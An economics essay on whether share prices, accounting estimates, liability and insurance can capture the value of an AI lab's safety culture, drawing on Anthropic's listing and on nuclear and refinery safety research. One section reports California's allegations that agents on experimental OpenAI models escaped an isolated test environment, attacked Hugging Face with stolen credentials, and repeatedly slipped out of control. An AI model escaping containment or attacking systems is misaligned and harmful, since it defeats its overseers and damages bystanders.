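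Ewens and colleagues still have to assume the depreciation rate, and they keep the customary 20 per cent. Most companies' SG&A changes slowly from year to year, and in that case a 30 per cent share with 20 per cent depreciation gives the same stock as a 15 per cent share with 10 per cent depreciation. They therefore cannot estimate both the share and the depreciation rate from prices.

The new percentages explain companies' market value slightly better than the older ones. Recorded assets alone account for 84.4 per cent of the variation in market value in the study's data. Adding intangible stocks calculated with the older percentages raises this to 85.6 per cent, and using the new percentages raises it to 86.1 per cent. The improvement is consistent across years and respectable for research on thousands of companies, but it would not justify much confidence in an estimate for a single company.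 The sample also contains no frontier AI lab, since it ends in 2017 and includes only listed companies bought by other listed companies.

### Anthropic at $83 a share

As a shortcut, investors often subtract recorded net assets from market value. Anthropic's offering in November 2026 is an unusually clean test of this method because Anthropic was the first company devoted to building frontier AI models to list its shares. It sold them at $83 each, valuing the company at about $1.49 trillion fully diluted, which includes shares still due to staff and others (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*).

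Recorded equity, the figure usually subtracted, is awkward to use in Anthropic's case. Oreskovic reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, most of it from the accounting treatment of convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. As Anthropic's shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and the increase counted as a loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes the notes as effectively converted already. Formally converting them removes a huge debt from the balance sheet without changing how the company works.

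Cash is easier to interpret. Mowshowitz read the October prospectus as showing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Williams (2026) found in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies with more cash at the end of June. According to Anthropic (2026), the offering then raised about $91.6 billion, and seven business partners paid another $26.0 billion for non-voting shares, both before costs.

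| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value at $83 a share | $1,490bn |
| Cash on hand before the offering | −$131bn |
| New money from the offering and the partners | −$118bn |
| Remainder | $1,241bn |

Roughly $1.24 trillion is left. Other recorded assets and debts would change this figure somewhat but could not explain most of it. The simplest reason not to call the remainder organisational capital is that it changed much faster than Anthropic's routines and shared knowledge plausibly could. The same subtraction would have left about $1.5 trillion after the first day of trading, but only about $750 billion nine days later, at the lower value Nolan reported.

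Most of the remainder is a bet on growth. Anthropic's quarterly revenue went from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion to $16.8 billion during 2026, by Williams's figures, and buyers at $83 were paying for many more such quarters. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026), Aswath Damodaran, a valuation specialist at New York University, set out to value the company along what he saw as its most likely path. He reached $1.48 trillion, with revenue approaching $1 trillion a year by 2036, as reported in 金融界's *幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), a Chinese news article about his valuation. His valuation depends on how big the market for AI becomes and how much of it Anthropic wins. It has no separate entry for organisational capital, yet it is within one per cent of the offering price.

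Anthropic's organisational capital may still be valuable, since good organisation is presumably one reason Damodaran expects the company to win a large share of the market. But subtracting expected growth from the remainder also removes the value of the organisation that would produce it. If growth is left in, the figure also includes the value of demand for AI, the company's name and any advantage it has in getting chips. The share price also reflects a guess about whether Anthropic's computing contracts, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion, will gain or lose the company money, which depends on demand.

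People who examine the same company can also disagree wildly. Damodaran's worst case had revenue of only $200 billion in 2036 and his best $1.5 trillion. Dina (2026), in *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*, reported that the research firm New Constructs thought the whole company might be worth $144 billion, barely more than the cash it already held. Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, offered a valuation of under $1 billion without a model, partly to make the point that the inputs to such exercises matter far more than the mathematics. He accepts that reasonable forecasts are possible for a mature electricity company. For an AI lab, a remainder calculated from the share price is subject to all this disagreement.

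### Staff who can leave

Even a perfectly informed share price would miss the part of organisational capital that key staff can claim. Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou work out the size of that part for a company whose key staff could leave for another employer or a start-up. To keep them, the company must promise pay worth at least as much as they could get by going:

staff's claim = (O ÷ r) × (x − r × C)

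Here O is the amount of organisational capital, x is what each unit would earn per year at the best alternative, C is the one-off cost of moving a unit, and r is the interest rate. Dividing by r gives the present value of a yearly sum that continues indefinitely.

Suppose a research team earns its lab $100 million a year. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, that is worth $1 billion. A rival could earn $65 million a year from the same team, after spending $50 million to move it. The move costs the equivalent of $5 million a year, so the team's claim is $60 million divided by 0.10, or $600 million. Shareholders keep $400 million, and only that part appears in the share price. If the rival then finds a way to earn $85 million from the team, the shareholders' part drops to $200 million, though the team's work has not changed at all. (The full model is more complicated, because staff may do better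 by waiting for a later opportunity.)

When Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou fit the model to American data, about half of the typical firm's total value is missing from its market value. The missing share was 42 per cent in 1975, 53 per cent in 2005 and 48 per cent in 2012. It is larger when people and assets move easily between firms. These figures depend on assumed values for the cost of moving, among other things. The two economists find some independent support in executive pay, which follows their estimate closely, but both series mostly rose over the same decades and so would probably have moved together anyway.

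In November 2023 OpenAI came close to a real test of what happens to a lab when most of its staff leave. On the 17th its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal power to do this but could not make the staff stay. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. He was back in under a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

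In the formula, C was unusually low. Microsoft already held a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied the computers it ran on, so a team that moved there together could have resumed much of its work. A share sale under way at the time valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and its investors could have lost a large part of that before any item on the balance sheet changed. The employees stayed, so nobody knows how much of the know-how would have survived the move. They also wanted a say in who ran the company, which the model leaves out.

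Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives employees other than the co-founders a small version of that say through a special class of shares. These shares carry votes on certain limited matters but no right to any money. By Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that elects most of the board. Employees also hold ordinary shares and options, which count towards the fully diluted valuation of $1.49 trillion. Part of the key staff's claim is therefore already in that valuation, so it would be a mistake to double the remainder to allow for the missing half.

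The bargaining power of key staff can help or harm safety. Researchers who would resign over a reckless launch might stop it, but those who would follow their chief executive anywhere can defeat a board trying to restrain him. The formula would give both groups the same claim.

### Why safety does not appear separately

The first obstacle to using these methods to value an AI lab's safety culture, or even just its safety know-how, is that companies do not report safety spending separately. A lab probably records its red team's costs as research, which Ewens and colleagues take out of SG&A before they estimate organisational capital. They put research in a separate stock of knowledge, which would also include the cost of making models more powerful. The organisational stock could then exclude spending on tests for dangerous behaviour but include part of the advertising budget. It could even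 rise after an accident, because the lawyers and public-relations advisers the lab hires afterwards are normally counted in SG&A.

Suppose a lab did publish the split, and that 3 per cent of the imaginary company's SG&A went on safety each year. The safety part of its $3.14 billion stock would be $94 million. Switching from the capitalised share for consumer businesses to the one for healthcare changes the whole stock by $3.1 billion, more than thirty times as much. A researcher could calculate the safety stock separately, but would need a capitalised share and a depreciation rate for safety work, and nobody has estimated either. The nearest figure for how fast skill at testing AI models goes out of date is the 46 per cent depreciation rate for high-technology research, which comes from companies doing other kinds of work.

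Acquisition prices would help only if buyers paid visibly different amounts for safe and careless labs. Ewens and colleagues count corporate culture as part of goodwill, along with management quality and advertising effectiveness. To isolate the price of safety, a researcher would need many sales of labs that differed in little besides their safety habits, but there are only a handful of frontier labs.

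The sales equation has a different defect, which is that it can give a lab a lower score for being careful. In the earlier example, an engineer's doubts delay a launch at one lab, while at the other she only writes a note. If both labs have increased their spending and staff at the same rate from the same sales, Lev and Radhakrishnan's formula gives them the same organisational capital in the year of the launch. The following year, the careful lab may well score lower, because the formula starts from the previous year's sales, which the delay reduced. A plain remainder would show the delay sooner, but also as a loss, and would mix it with the effects of that year's luck, a competitor's bad launch and the price of rented chips.

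Finally, what a lab spends on safety is a poor guide to what its people have learned. If half of an experienced red team leaves and the lab hires beginners on the same salaries, its spending and the estimated stock stay the same, even though it has lost people who could sense when a model had recognised a test. If the team learns to run the same tests at half the cost, the estimated stock begins to shrink. An outsider would learn more from how long the testers had worked there and what they had caught.

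## Whether a share price can contain the value of safety

Share prices could leave out most of the value of safety even if every lab published its safety budget, how long its testers had worked there and the problems they had found, and investors understood all of it. A share entitles its owner to part of a company's profits, but an AI accident may do most of its damage to people who own no shares. Ordinary organisational capital doesn't have this problem. Wal-Mart's supply system was missing from its accounts, but it raised its profits, so an investor who understood the system had a reason to pay more for the shares.

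### A worthwhile programme that lowers the price

An imaginary lab has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that does $500 billion of damage. A safety programme costing $1 billion a year would cut that chance to 0.5 per cent. On average, the programme would save society $2.5 billion of damage a year, two and a half times its cost.

The programme is worth less to shareholders. The lab can pay its victims at most $100 billion, and the law doesn't make shareholders cover the rest. The programme therefore saves them 0.5 per cent of $100 billion, or $0.5 billion a year, but costs them $1 billion a year. Investors with perfect information would mark the shares down. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, losing $0.5 billion a year indefinitely reduces the lab's value by $5 billion.

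Economists call such a company *judgment-proof*, because no court can collect money that the company doesn't have. The programme would pay for itself only if the lab stood to lose at least $200 billion in the accident. Anthropic might just have that much to lose, since its cash and the proceeds of its offering together came to about $250 billion. But it has signed computing contracts worth roughly $800 billion, so victims might have to compete with its suppliers for the money.

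Many shareholders own part of nearly every listed company, so an accident would hurt them through their other holdings too. They might sensibly vote for the lab's safety programme for that reason. Their support wouldn't raise the lab's share price, which depends on the lab's own profits.

Anthropic's legal form also gives its directors room to approve such a programme without claiming that it is profitable. Anthropic states on the cover of its prospectus that it is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. However, someone who buys a share still receives none of what other people gain from the programme.

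Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus is written for that buyer. It treats job losses and rogue agents as possible costs to Anthropic. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, wants the company to publish a second document about the harm to everyone else. His examples of people AI has already harmed include Kenyan workers who had to label traumatic content. He also argues that such harm could eventually cost shareholders money. If he is right, the gap between the private and the social sum is smaller than it looks.

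How much smaller depends on what else the lab would lose in an accident. Lost customers, higher pay for nervous staff and a ban on the next launch would all count towards the $200 billion, along with any compensation.

### What customers pay for

In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an interview from before the offering, Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook listed how a misbehaving AI model could hurt investors: legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and damage to the trust of business customers. He considered trust especially important for selling to banks and hospitals. Those customers give AI agents access to real systems, so a failure could do them a lot of damage. Switching is expensive once a lab's models are part of a customer's daily work, so a lab that wins trust early may keep the revenue for years.

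That argument is plausible, but it comes from one analyst and has no figures to support it. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled during 2026 while the company presented itself as the careful AI lab, but its customers may have been paying for safety or simply for a good coding tool.

At least one large customer objected to the safeguards. According to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in late February 2026, in effect blacklisting it. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said this was because Anthropic's chief executive had refused to remove safeguards from its model. Anthropic sued, but a judge let the blacklisting stand.

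Customers also care mainly about harm to themselves. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its data or wreck its records. It has much less reason to ask how the lab contains unfinished models that the bank will never use. Such models caused the best-documented accident so far.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment that was supposed to be isolated and attacked Hugging Face. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI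 says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards into the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them while it trains and experiments. If that is true, OpenAI was spending less on safety where customers wouldn't notice, and Hugging Face, a bystander, bore the consequences.

Bonta's lawyers also describe the externality, writing that people who use computers connected to the internet should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. They blame an internal culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, and allege that OpenAI broke its own policies. They say OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

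No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

California is suing OpenAI under two older bodies of law, public nuisance and unfair competition, and argues that the company's culture led it to break them. The law can thus be enforced against a poor safety culture only through the acts and statements it leads to.

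The amount of money at stake is very uncertain. California's unfair-competition law has long capped civil penalties at $2,500 per violation, so the maximum penalty depends on how the court counts violations. It would be $200,000 if the court counted one for each of 80 losses of control, but $25 billion if it counted one for each of, say, ten million Californians who relied on a misleading statement. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the risky practices. Economists have no good way of separating the profit that came from careless testing from the profit that came from everything else a lab does.

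A court order to change those practices may matter more than the money, because OpenAI would have to comply even if the safer method were unprofitable and the share price never moved.

The suit could also make labs say less. Liability for harm gives a lab a reason to be careful, but the suit also claims that OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure testing were deceptive, which gives labs' lawyers a reason to keep such statements vague. A lab that had made no promises would be harder to accuse of breaking them. Anthropic warns investors, in a line Chakravorti quotes, that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

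### Insurers, recruits and regulators

Insurance could do a good deal to make safety visible to investors. Suppose an insurer covered the imaginary lab for the $100 billion it can pay. Ignoring the insurer's own costs and profit, the premium would be $1 billion a year without the programme and $0.5 billion with it. The saving is the same $0.5 billion as before, so insurance adds nothing to the lab's incentive. But a saving on a yearly bill is much easier to see than a slightly lower chance of a disaster, and the insurer would have a strong reason to find out whether the programme worked. (American nuclear insurers already use ratings of power plants in this way.)

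For AI, insurers have mostly been moving in the other direction. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one person who knew the policy said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is 0.3 per cent of the imaginary lab's $100 billion.

*Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses that American insurers can add to commercial liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Another removes only personal and advertising injury, which includes libel, and the third applies to injury and damage from a company's products and finished work. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that more and more insurers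 were asking state regulators for permission to use the clauses. By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) was reporting that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

However, Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, found that insurers are split over AI and have no clear standard, and that many policies don't mention it at all. Claims under those policies could end in dispute. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) of the think-tank CSIS proposes four government measures to build a proper market for AI insurance.

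A blanket insurance exclusion for AI applies to careful and careless labs alike, so investors learn nothing about either from it. It might still help indirectly. A hospital that loses its cover for AI has more reason to ask its supplier to promise compensation, and a supplier that agrees has more to lose from a failure. That promise would again protect customers but not bystanders.

A careful lab probably has an advantage in recruitment too, because some researchers would rather work at one. In the earlier example of staff who can leave, a research team's claim on its employer was worth $600 million. If the team would give up $5 million a year to stay somewhere it trusted, its claim would fall to $550 million and shareholders would keep the other $50 million. That gain depends on staff believing the lab is safe, and they are hard to fool. For example, David Robinson wrote OpenAI's safety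 reports and still left over its culture.

Regulation affects profits through fines and delayed launches, but it often falls on the whole industry. Rolfes didn't see it as much of a hurdle for Anthropic, since a company only has to meet each country's standard. A lab that already exceeds the standard gains when its rivals have to catch up, but it can also suffer for their mistakes. After the Hugging Face break-in, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI. Attorney General Sunday's office, in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, warned about the consequences of releasing powerful systems without enough safeguards. New rules prompted by such concerns would also bind the careful labs.

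### What happens to share prices when culture is public

Nobody has measured how investors price an AI lab's safety culture. The nearest evidence is about how companies treat their staff, whether managers keep their word, and what happens to companies after explosions.

Edmans (2011), in *Does the Stock Market Fully Value Intangibles?*, studied companies on the list of the 100 best to work for in America. Two-thirds of a company's score came from an anonymous survey of 250 randomly chosen employees, and the rest from an institute's own assessment. Edmans tracked a hypothetical portfolio of companies on the list from 1984 to 2009, updating it after each new list came out, and it included 244 companies in all. After he adjusted for common sources of risk, the portfolio earned 3.5 per cent a year more than expected, or 2.1 per cent more when he compared each company with its industry.

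The extra return was slightly higher, at about 3.8 per cent, after 1998, when *Fortune* magazine began publishing the list every year. A lack of information alone therefore doesn't explain why investors didn't pay in full for staff satisfaction. Edmans suggests that they may have doubted that happy staff were good for profits, or used valuation methods that left satisfaction out. The study can't prove that satisfaction caused the returns, since good management might produce both.

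His results are discouraging for anyone who hopes that publishing a safety score would be enough to get the value of safety into the share price. The companies that treated their staff well kept reporting better profits than investors expected, and their shares rose by 1.2 to 1.7 per cent a year more than their peers' around those profit announcements. The extra return faded by the fifth year. So investors learned the value of good treatment from profits rather than from the list. A safety programme that prevents a rare accident produces no such good news, so even these results may be too hopeful a guide to how investors would value safety.

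A company's statements about its own culture are worth even less. *The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2013; final journal version 2015) examined the values that 500 large American companies advertised on their websites. Integrity appeared on 70 per cent of the sites. The paper found no significant link between advertised values and performance, possibly because any company can claim such values.

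They then used the survey behind the best-employers list, which covered staff at more than 1,000 companies, to measure whether employees thought their managers were honest and kept their word. This measure did correlate with performance. When perceived integrity was one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average), the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of its assets was 0.19 standard deviations higher, and profitability was 0.09 standard deviations higher. Contented employees may give good marks for everything, so the economists controlled for answers to questions that should have been unrelated to integrity, such as whether the workplace was physically safe. The link remained, although it is still only a correlation.

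Guiso and colleagues found that listed companies scored 0.21 standard deviations lower on integrity than similar private ones. They think a manager who watches the share price will underinvest in whatever investors undervalue. Severe public punishment for misconduct warns other staff, but investors in a listed company may take it as a sign of worse to come, so the chief executive is tempted to punish too lightly. A listed lab that found a serious lapse in its testing would face the same temptation. Companies with venture-capital backing showed no drop in integrity on listing, which is mildly encouraging for Anthropic.

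Investors do react after an accident. In an event study of 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries between 1990 and 2005, the economists Gunther Capelle-Blancard and Marie-Aude Laguna compared the owners' share price movements around each explosion with those expected from the wider market's performance. The owners lost 1.3 per cent of their market value on average over the first two days. The loss was larger by about $164 million for each casualty and $1 billion for a release of toxic chemicals.

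A 1.3 per cent fall in Anthropic's value at its offering price would be about $19 billion, far below the $200 billion at which the programme pays for itself. This is a rough comparison, because chemical explosions are much smaller than the accident in the example. Event studies also measure only shareholders' losses, which may be a small fraction of the neighbours' losses.

### Advantage or handicap

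Anthropic's president has said that a safety-first culture sets the company apart, and there is a reasonable commercial argument for the claim. Rivals can match a model's abilities within months, but they need longer to build the same trust. Nvidia can also offer capable models cheaply because it mainly wants to sell chips. Rolfes thinks Anthropic will have to stand out by its products, its relationships with businesses and its reputation for reliable performance.

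The opposing view is that a lab that spends time on safety loses to one that doesn't. SAN describes a scenario in which a listed Anthropic faces angry investors because OpenAI released a stronger chatbot while Anthropic was being careful. Rolfes also tells investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow releases or limit what Anthropic can charge for its most capable models.

Delaying a model can easily cost more than running the safety programme. Anthropic's revenue of $16.8 billion a quarter is about $5.6 billion a month. If a new model would raise revenue by a tenth, holding it back for one month would cost $560 million. The imaginary lab's shareholders gain $500 million a year from a programme that halves the risk of disaster, so a one-month delay would cancel that year's gain, even before counting customers who left for a faster rival and stayed there.

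Both sides can be right about different kinds of safety. Competition rewards a lab for protecting its customers, who can switch to a rival. The pressure to cut corners is stronger when containing experimental models, which protects people who are not customers. Guiso and colleagues suggest that a company can resist this pressure by treating a principle as a value that staff must respect at all times, so that nobody weighs it against this year's profit. A safety culture of this kind would keep the containment programme running even if it cost shareholders more than it returned to them, but it is unclear whether the culture would survive years of that expense.

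SAN expected the offering to show whether investors thought safety added to a lab's value or reduced it. Anthropic's shares closed 17 per cent above the offering price on their first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The company then lost much of that value within days. The $5 billion effect in the example is about a third of 1 per cent of Anthropic's value at the offering price. Even if investors priced that effect perfectly, nobody could find it among share price movements as large as these.

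### What information could change

The table repeats the example with different assumptions about what investors know and what the lab would lose, keeping the interest rate at 10 per cent. The last column shows how adopting the programme changes the lab's value.

| What investors can see | Lab's loss in an accident | Change in value |
|---|---|---|
| The cost only | $100bn | −$10bn |
| The cost and the lower risk | $100bn | −$5bn |
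| The cost and the lower risk | $200bn | None |
| The cost and the lower risk | $500bn | +$15bn |
| The cost only | $500bn | −$10bn |

Better information alone closes $5 billion of the $25 billion gap between the first and fourth rows. Closing the other $20 billion also requires the lab to bear the full damage. In the last row, full liability doesn't raise the share price, because investors can't see that the programme works. These proportions come from invented figures. If the accident were small enough for the lab to pay for in full, and the courts made it pay, better information would close the whole gap.

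For the largest accidents, the lab's ability to pay limits the effect of stricter liability. A court can order the imaginary lab to pay $500 billion, but it will collect only $100 billion. Legislators could require labs to insure against damages greater than their assets, but insurers seem unlikely to sell such cover at present.

The remaining option is to act before the accident. Suppose a regulator requires the programme and fines any lab without it $0.6 billion a year. Dropping the programme would then save $1 billion a year but cost $1.1 billion, counting the fine and the extra $0.5 billion of expected losses. The shares would still be worth up to $5 billion less than with no rule, though the loss would be somewhat smaller if every lab faced the same cost and could pass part of it on to customers. But investors would no longer gain when a manager cut the programme. This works only if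 the regulator can tell a programme that halves the risk from one that merely costs $1 billion a year, before there are any accidents to count.

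## How hazardous industries measure safety culture, and how well the measures predict accidents

Nuclear plants, oil refineries and aircraft makers also have to judge safety before there are any accidents to count. They survey and interview staff, read documents and track small failures. Organisations with better survey scores tend to have fewer accidents, but the link is weak. The scores can help an inspector decide where to look first, but they can't show with much confidence which of two AI labs is safer.

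### Why a clean record proves little

Suppose every model release carries the same chance p of a serious accident, and one release has no effect on the next. The chance of n clean releases in a row is (1 − p)^n. By the usual 95 per cent standard, a value of p remains plausible until it would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. (The table gives exact values, since the shortcut runs a little high for short records.)

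| Clean releases | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

So a lab with 50 clean releases could still have a failure rate of 6 per cent. The imaginary lab whose safety programme cuts its yearly risk of disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent would need about 300 clean years just to show that the risk was below 1 per cent.

Real releases are also less informative than this. Each new model can do things the last one couldn't, so past releases are a poor guide to the next. Failures can also go unnoticed, as when OpenAI missed the attack on Hugging Face for days.

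### From sixty statements to one score

Safety climate is what staff say in surveys about how their organisation treats safety. In 2010 INPO, the American nuclear operators' own institute, ran a climate survey at 63 of the country's 65 nuclear sites. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) explain how the survey worked and compare its scores with the plants' records in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*. Two of the three work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the third works for INPO.

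The designers started with 110 statements, drawn from official descriptions of a good safety culture and from earlier surveys. They chose about 100 people at random from each site and emailed them a link. Just under half replied, which left 2,876 usable questionnaires, or about 46 per site. Each person rated every statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), or chose "do not know". The researchers then dropped statements that confused people, repeated others or had little to do with the rest. Sixty remained, in nine groups, of which these are four:

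| Group | What one of its statements says | Average rating for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Management commitment | People here routinely get rewards for reporting safety issues | 5.07 |
| Questioning attitude | Staff promptly report conditions that can affect safety | 5.93 |
| Prioritising safety | Safety comes before production goals here | 5.98 |
| Personal responsibility | Raising safety concerns is my job | 6.54 |

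A site's score is the average across statements and people, and the industry's average was 5.61. A site's average describes its culture only if people there broadly agree. The published figures imply that the site where people work explains only about 6 per cent of the variation in their answers. Averaging the answers of 46 people cancels out much of the remaining variation and gives a site score with a reliability of about 0.73. A reliability of 1 would mean no random error, and researchers usually want at least 0.70. If a red team of ten gave answers as scattered as these, the reliability of its average would be about 0.37, so a survey is a poor way to judge a small team.

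The choice of statements also matters. Zohar and Luria (2005) argue that the best indicators are the policies and practices that managers enact, which staff have to distinguish from those that managers declare. In the earlier example of two labs with the same policy, staff at both could truthfully agree that the policy puts safety first, so telling the labs apart would require asking what happened to the last person who delayed a launch.

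### Interviews, documents and small failures

Interviewers assessing safety culture usually put the same questions to people at several levels of an organisation. They ask for recent cases rather than opinions, such as when someone last stopped the work, who objected, and what happened afterwards to the person who stopped it. They can then look for the case in shift logs, minutes or repair records, and watch whether people follow the procedures they described.

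Small failures happen often enough to count, so they provide another kind of evidence. Morrow and colleagues used data on unplanned reactor shutdowns, human errors, production lost to unexpected events and chemical impurities in the plant's systems. They also counted inspectors' findings that suggested a wider weakness, and safety complaints that staff took to the regulator.

These counts can be hard to interpret. A jump in near-miss reports may mean that a plant has become more dangerous or that its staff have become more honest. A jump in complaints to the regulator may mean that staff no longer trust the plant's own channels, though the same reports made internally would have been a good sign.

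### Whether the scores predict accidents

Most of the evidence consists of correlations. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and here a negative figure means better scores go with fewer accidents. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of 90 earlier studies. Across 421 work groups and organisations, the correlation between a group's average climate score and its accidents and injuries was −0.39. Among individuals it was only −0.14, perhaps because one person's answers reflect temperament as well as the workplace.

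The group-level link between safety climate and accidents was, if anything, stronger when the accident figures came from medical or official records, so it doesn't seem to arise because gloomy people both rate their employer lower and recall more accidents. The bigger weakness is that only 12 of the 90 studies followed people over time, so most could not show whether a poor climate came before or after the accidents.

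*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated studies by whether they measured safety climate or injuries first. When climate was measured first, better group climate correlated with fewer later injuries (−0.24). When injuries were counted first, more injuries correlated with a worse climate afterwards (−0.29). Beus and colleagues call the difference very small and think that climate and injuries each affect the other. A low climate score may therefore warn of future accidents, or it may simply reflect staff's memory of a past one.

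The −0.24 is also an average over very different settings. Beus and colleagues estimate that the true correlation could range from −0.65 in some workplaces to +0.18 in others. Questions about whether managers are committed to safety were the best predictors, at −0.30, and the range for these stayed below zero. Prediction got worse as the period after the survey grew longer, so the results of a single survey of an AI lab may not stay reliable for years.

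Some questionnaires had also exaggerated the link between past injuries and safety climate because they asked how dangerous the job was, and staff in dangerous jobs get hurt more often whatever the culture. Cooper and Phillips had already warned in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* (2004) that the path from climate through behaviour to accidents was "not as clear cut as commonly assumed".

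The nuclear study is closer to what an AI regulator would want, because it compares whole organisations and covers the reactor's safety as well as injuries to staff. Morrow and colleagues compared each site's overall survey score with 11 measures, in the year of the survey and again a year later. Of the 22 correlations, 13 were statistically significant, ranging from −0.26 to −0.45. Chance alone would produce about one significant result. The rate of ordinary workplace accidents was the only measure with no significant link to the overall score in either year.

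Staff ratings of whether colleagues questioned things and reported problems correlated more strongly with the next year's complaints to the regulator (−0.48) than did their ratings of whether safety came before production (−0.21). One possible reason is that everybody has learned to agree with the slogan "safety comes first", whereas people can see for themselves whether a colleague reports a fault.

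### What correlations of this size allow

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with variation in the other. A climate score therefore accounts for 15 per cent of the variation in accidents at a correlation of −0.39 and 6 per cent at −0.24. The last column shows how often the organisation with the better score would also have the better accident record if two were picked at random, assuming both measures roughly follow a bell curve. Chance alone would give 50 per cent.

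| Evidence | Correlation | Bet wins |
|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues, groups, mostly no follow-up | −0.39 | 63% |
| Beus and colleagues, climate and later injuries | −0.24 | 58% |
| Morrow and colleagues, unplanned shutdowns in the same year | −0.37 | 62% |
| Morrow and colleagues, unplanned shutdowns a year later | −0.27 | 59% |

A measure that picks the safer of two organisations 58 times in 100 is useful to someone who makes many decisions with it. A company with forty plants could send its inspectors to the ten lowest scorers first and would probably find more problems there than at ten plants chosen at random. An investor with shares in hundreds of industrial companies might also gain a little. But a regulator deciding whether to penalise a particular lab can't rely on such a measure. Morrow and colleagues also note that nobody has established a score below which a safety culture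 counts as unhealthy, and that researchers disagree about whether such a threshold makes sense.

The true link might be stronger than the nuclear study found. The same regulator oversaw all 63 sites, and correlations shrink when the organisations studied are similar. AI labs may differ more from one another. But there are too few frontier labs to repeat the study on them, and a score based on nuclear workers' answers may not measure the same thing in a software company.

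### Texas City and the wrong kind of safety

The injuries in most of these studies are cuts, falls and strains. A company can get better at preventing those while the risk of a major accident grows. On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, urged BP to commission an outside review of its safety culture. BP set up and paid for an 11-member panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state.

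The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) visited all five of BP's American refineries, interviewed staff and managers, surveyed the workforce, held public meetings nearby, read company documents and had technical consultants review how each refinery controlled its hazards. It distinguished *personal safety* (accidents such as falls, which mostly hurt one worker at a time) from *process safety* (leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many people inside and outside the plant). BP had concentrated on personal safety, greatly improved it, and taken the falling injury rate as a sign that process safety was acceptable too. The panel concluded that this had given BP "a false sense of confidence".

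The nuclear results fit the same distinction, since survey scores tracked reactor shutdowns but not workplace accidents. An AI lab could repeat BP's mistake by judging its safety by how often its chatbot gives offensive answers. That number could fall without the lab getting any better at keeping experimental agents inside a test environment.

The panel's comparison of the refineries also shows a risk of relying on surveys. It found a very open and trusting atmosphere at the Cherry Point refinery, and a lack of trust at Texas City, Toledo and Whiting. But at all five refineries, including Cherry Point, it found instances of people tolerating serious departures from safe practice. Staff who trust their managers may rate them highly in a survey even while everyone is getting used to the same hazard.

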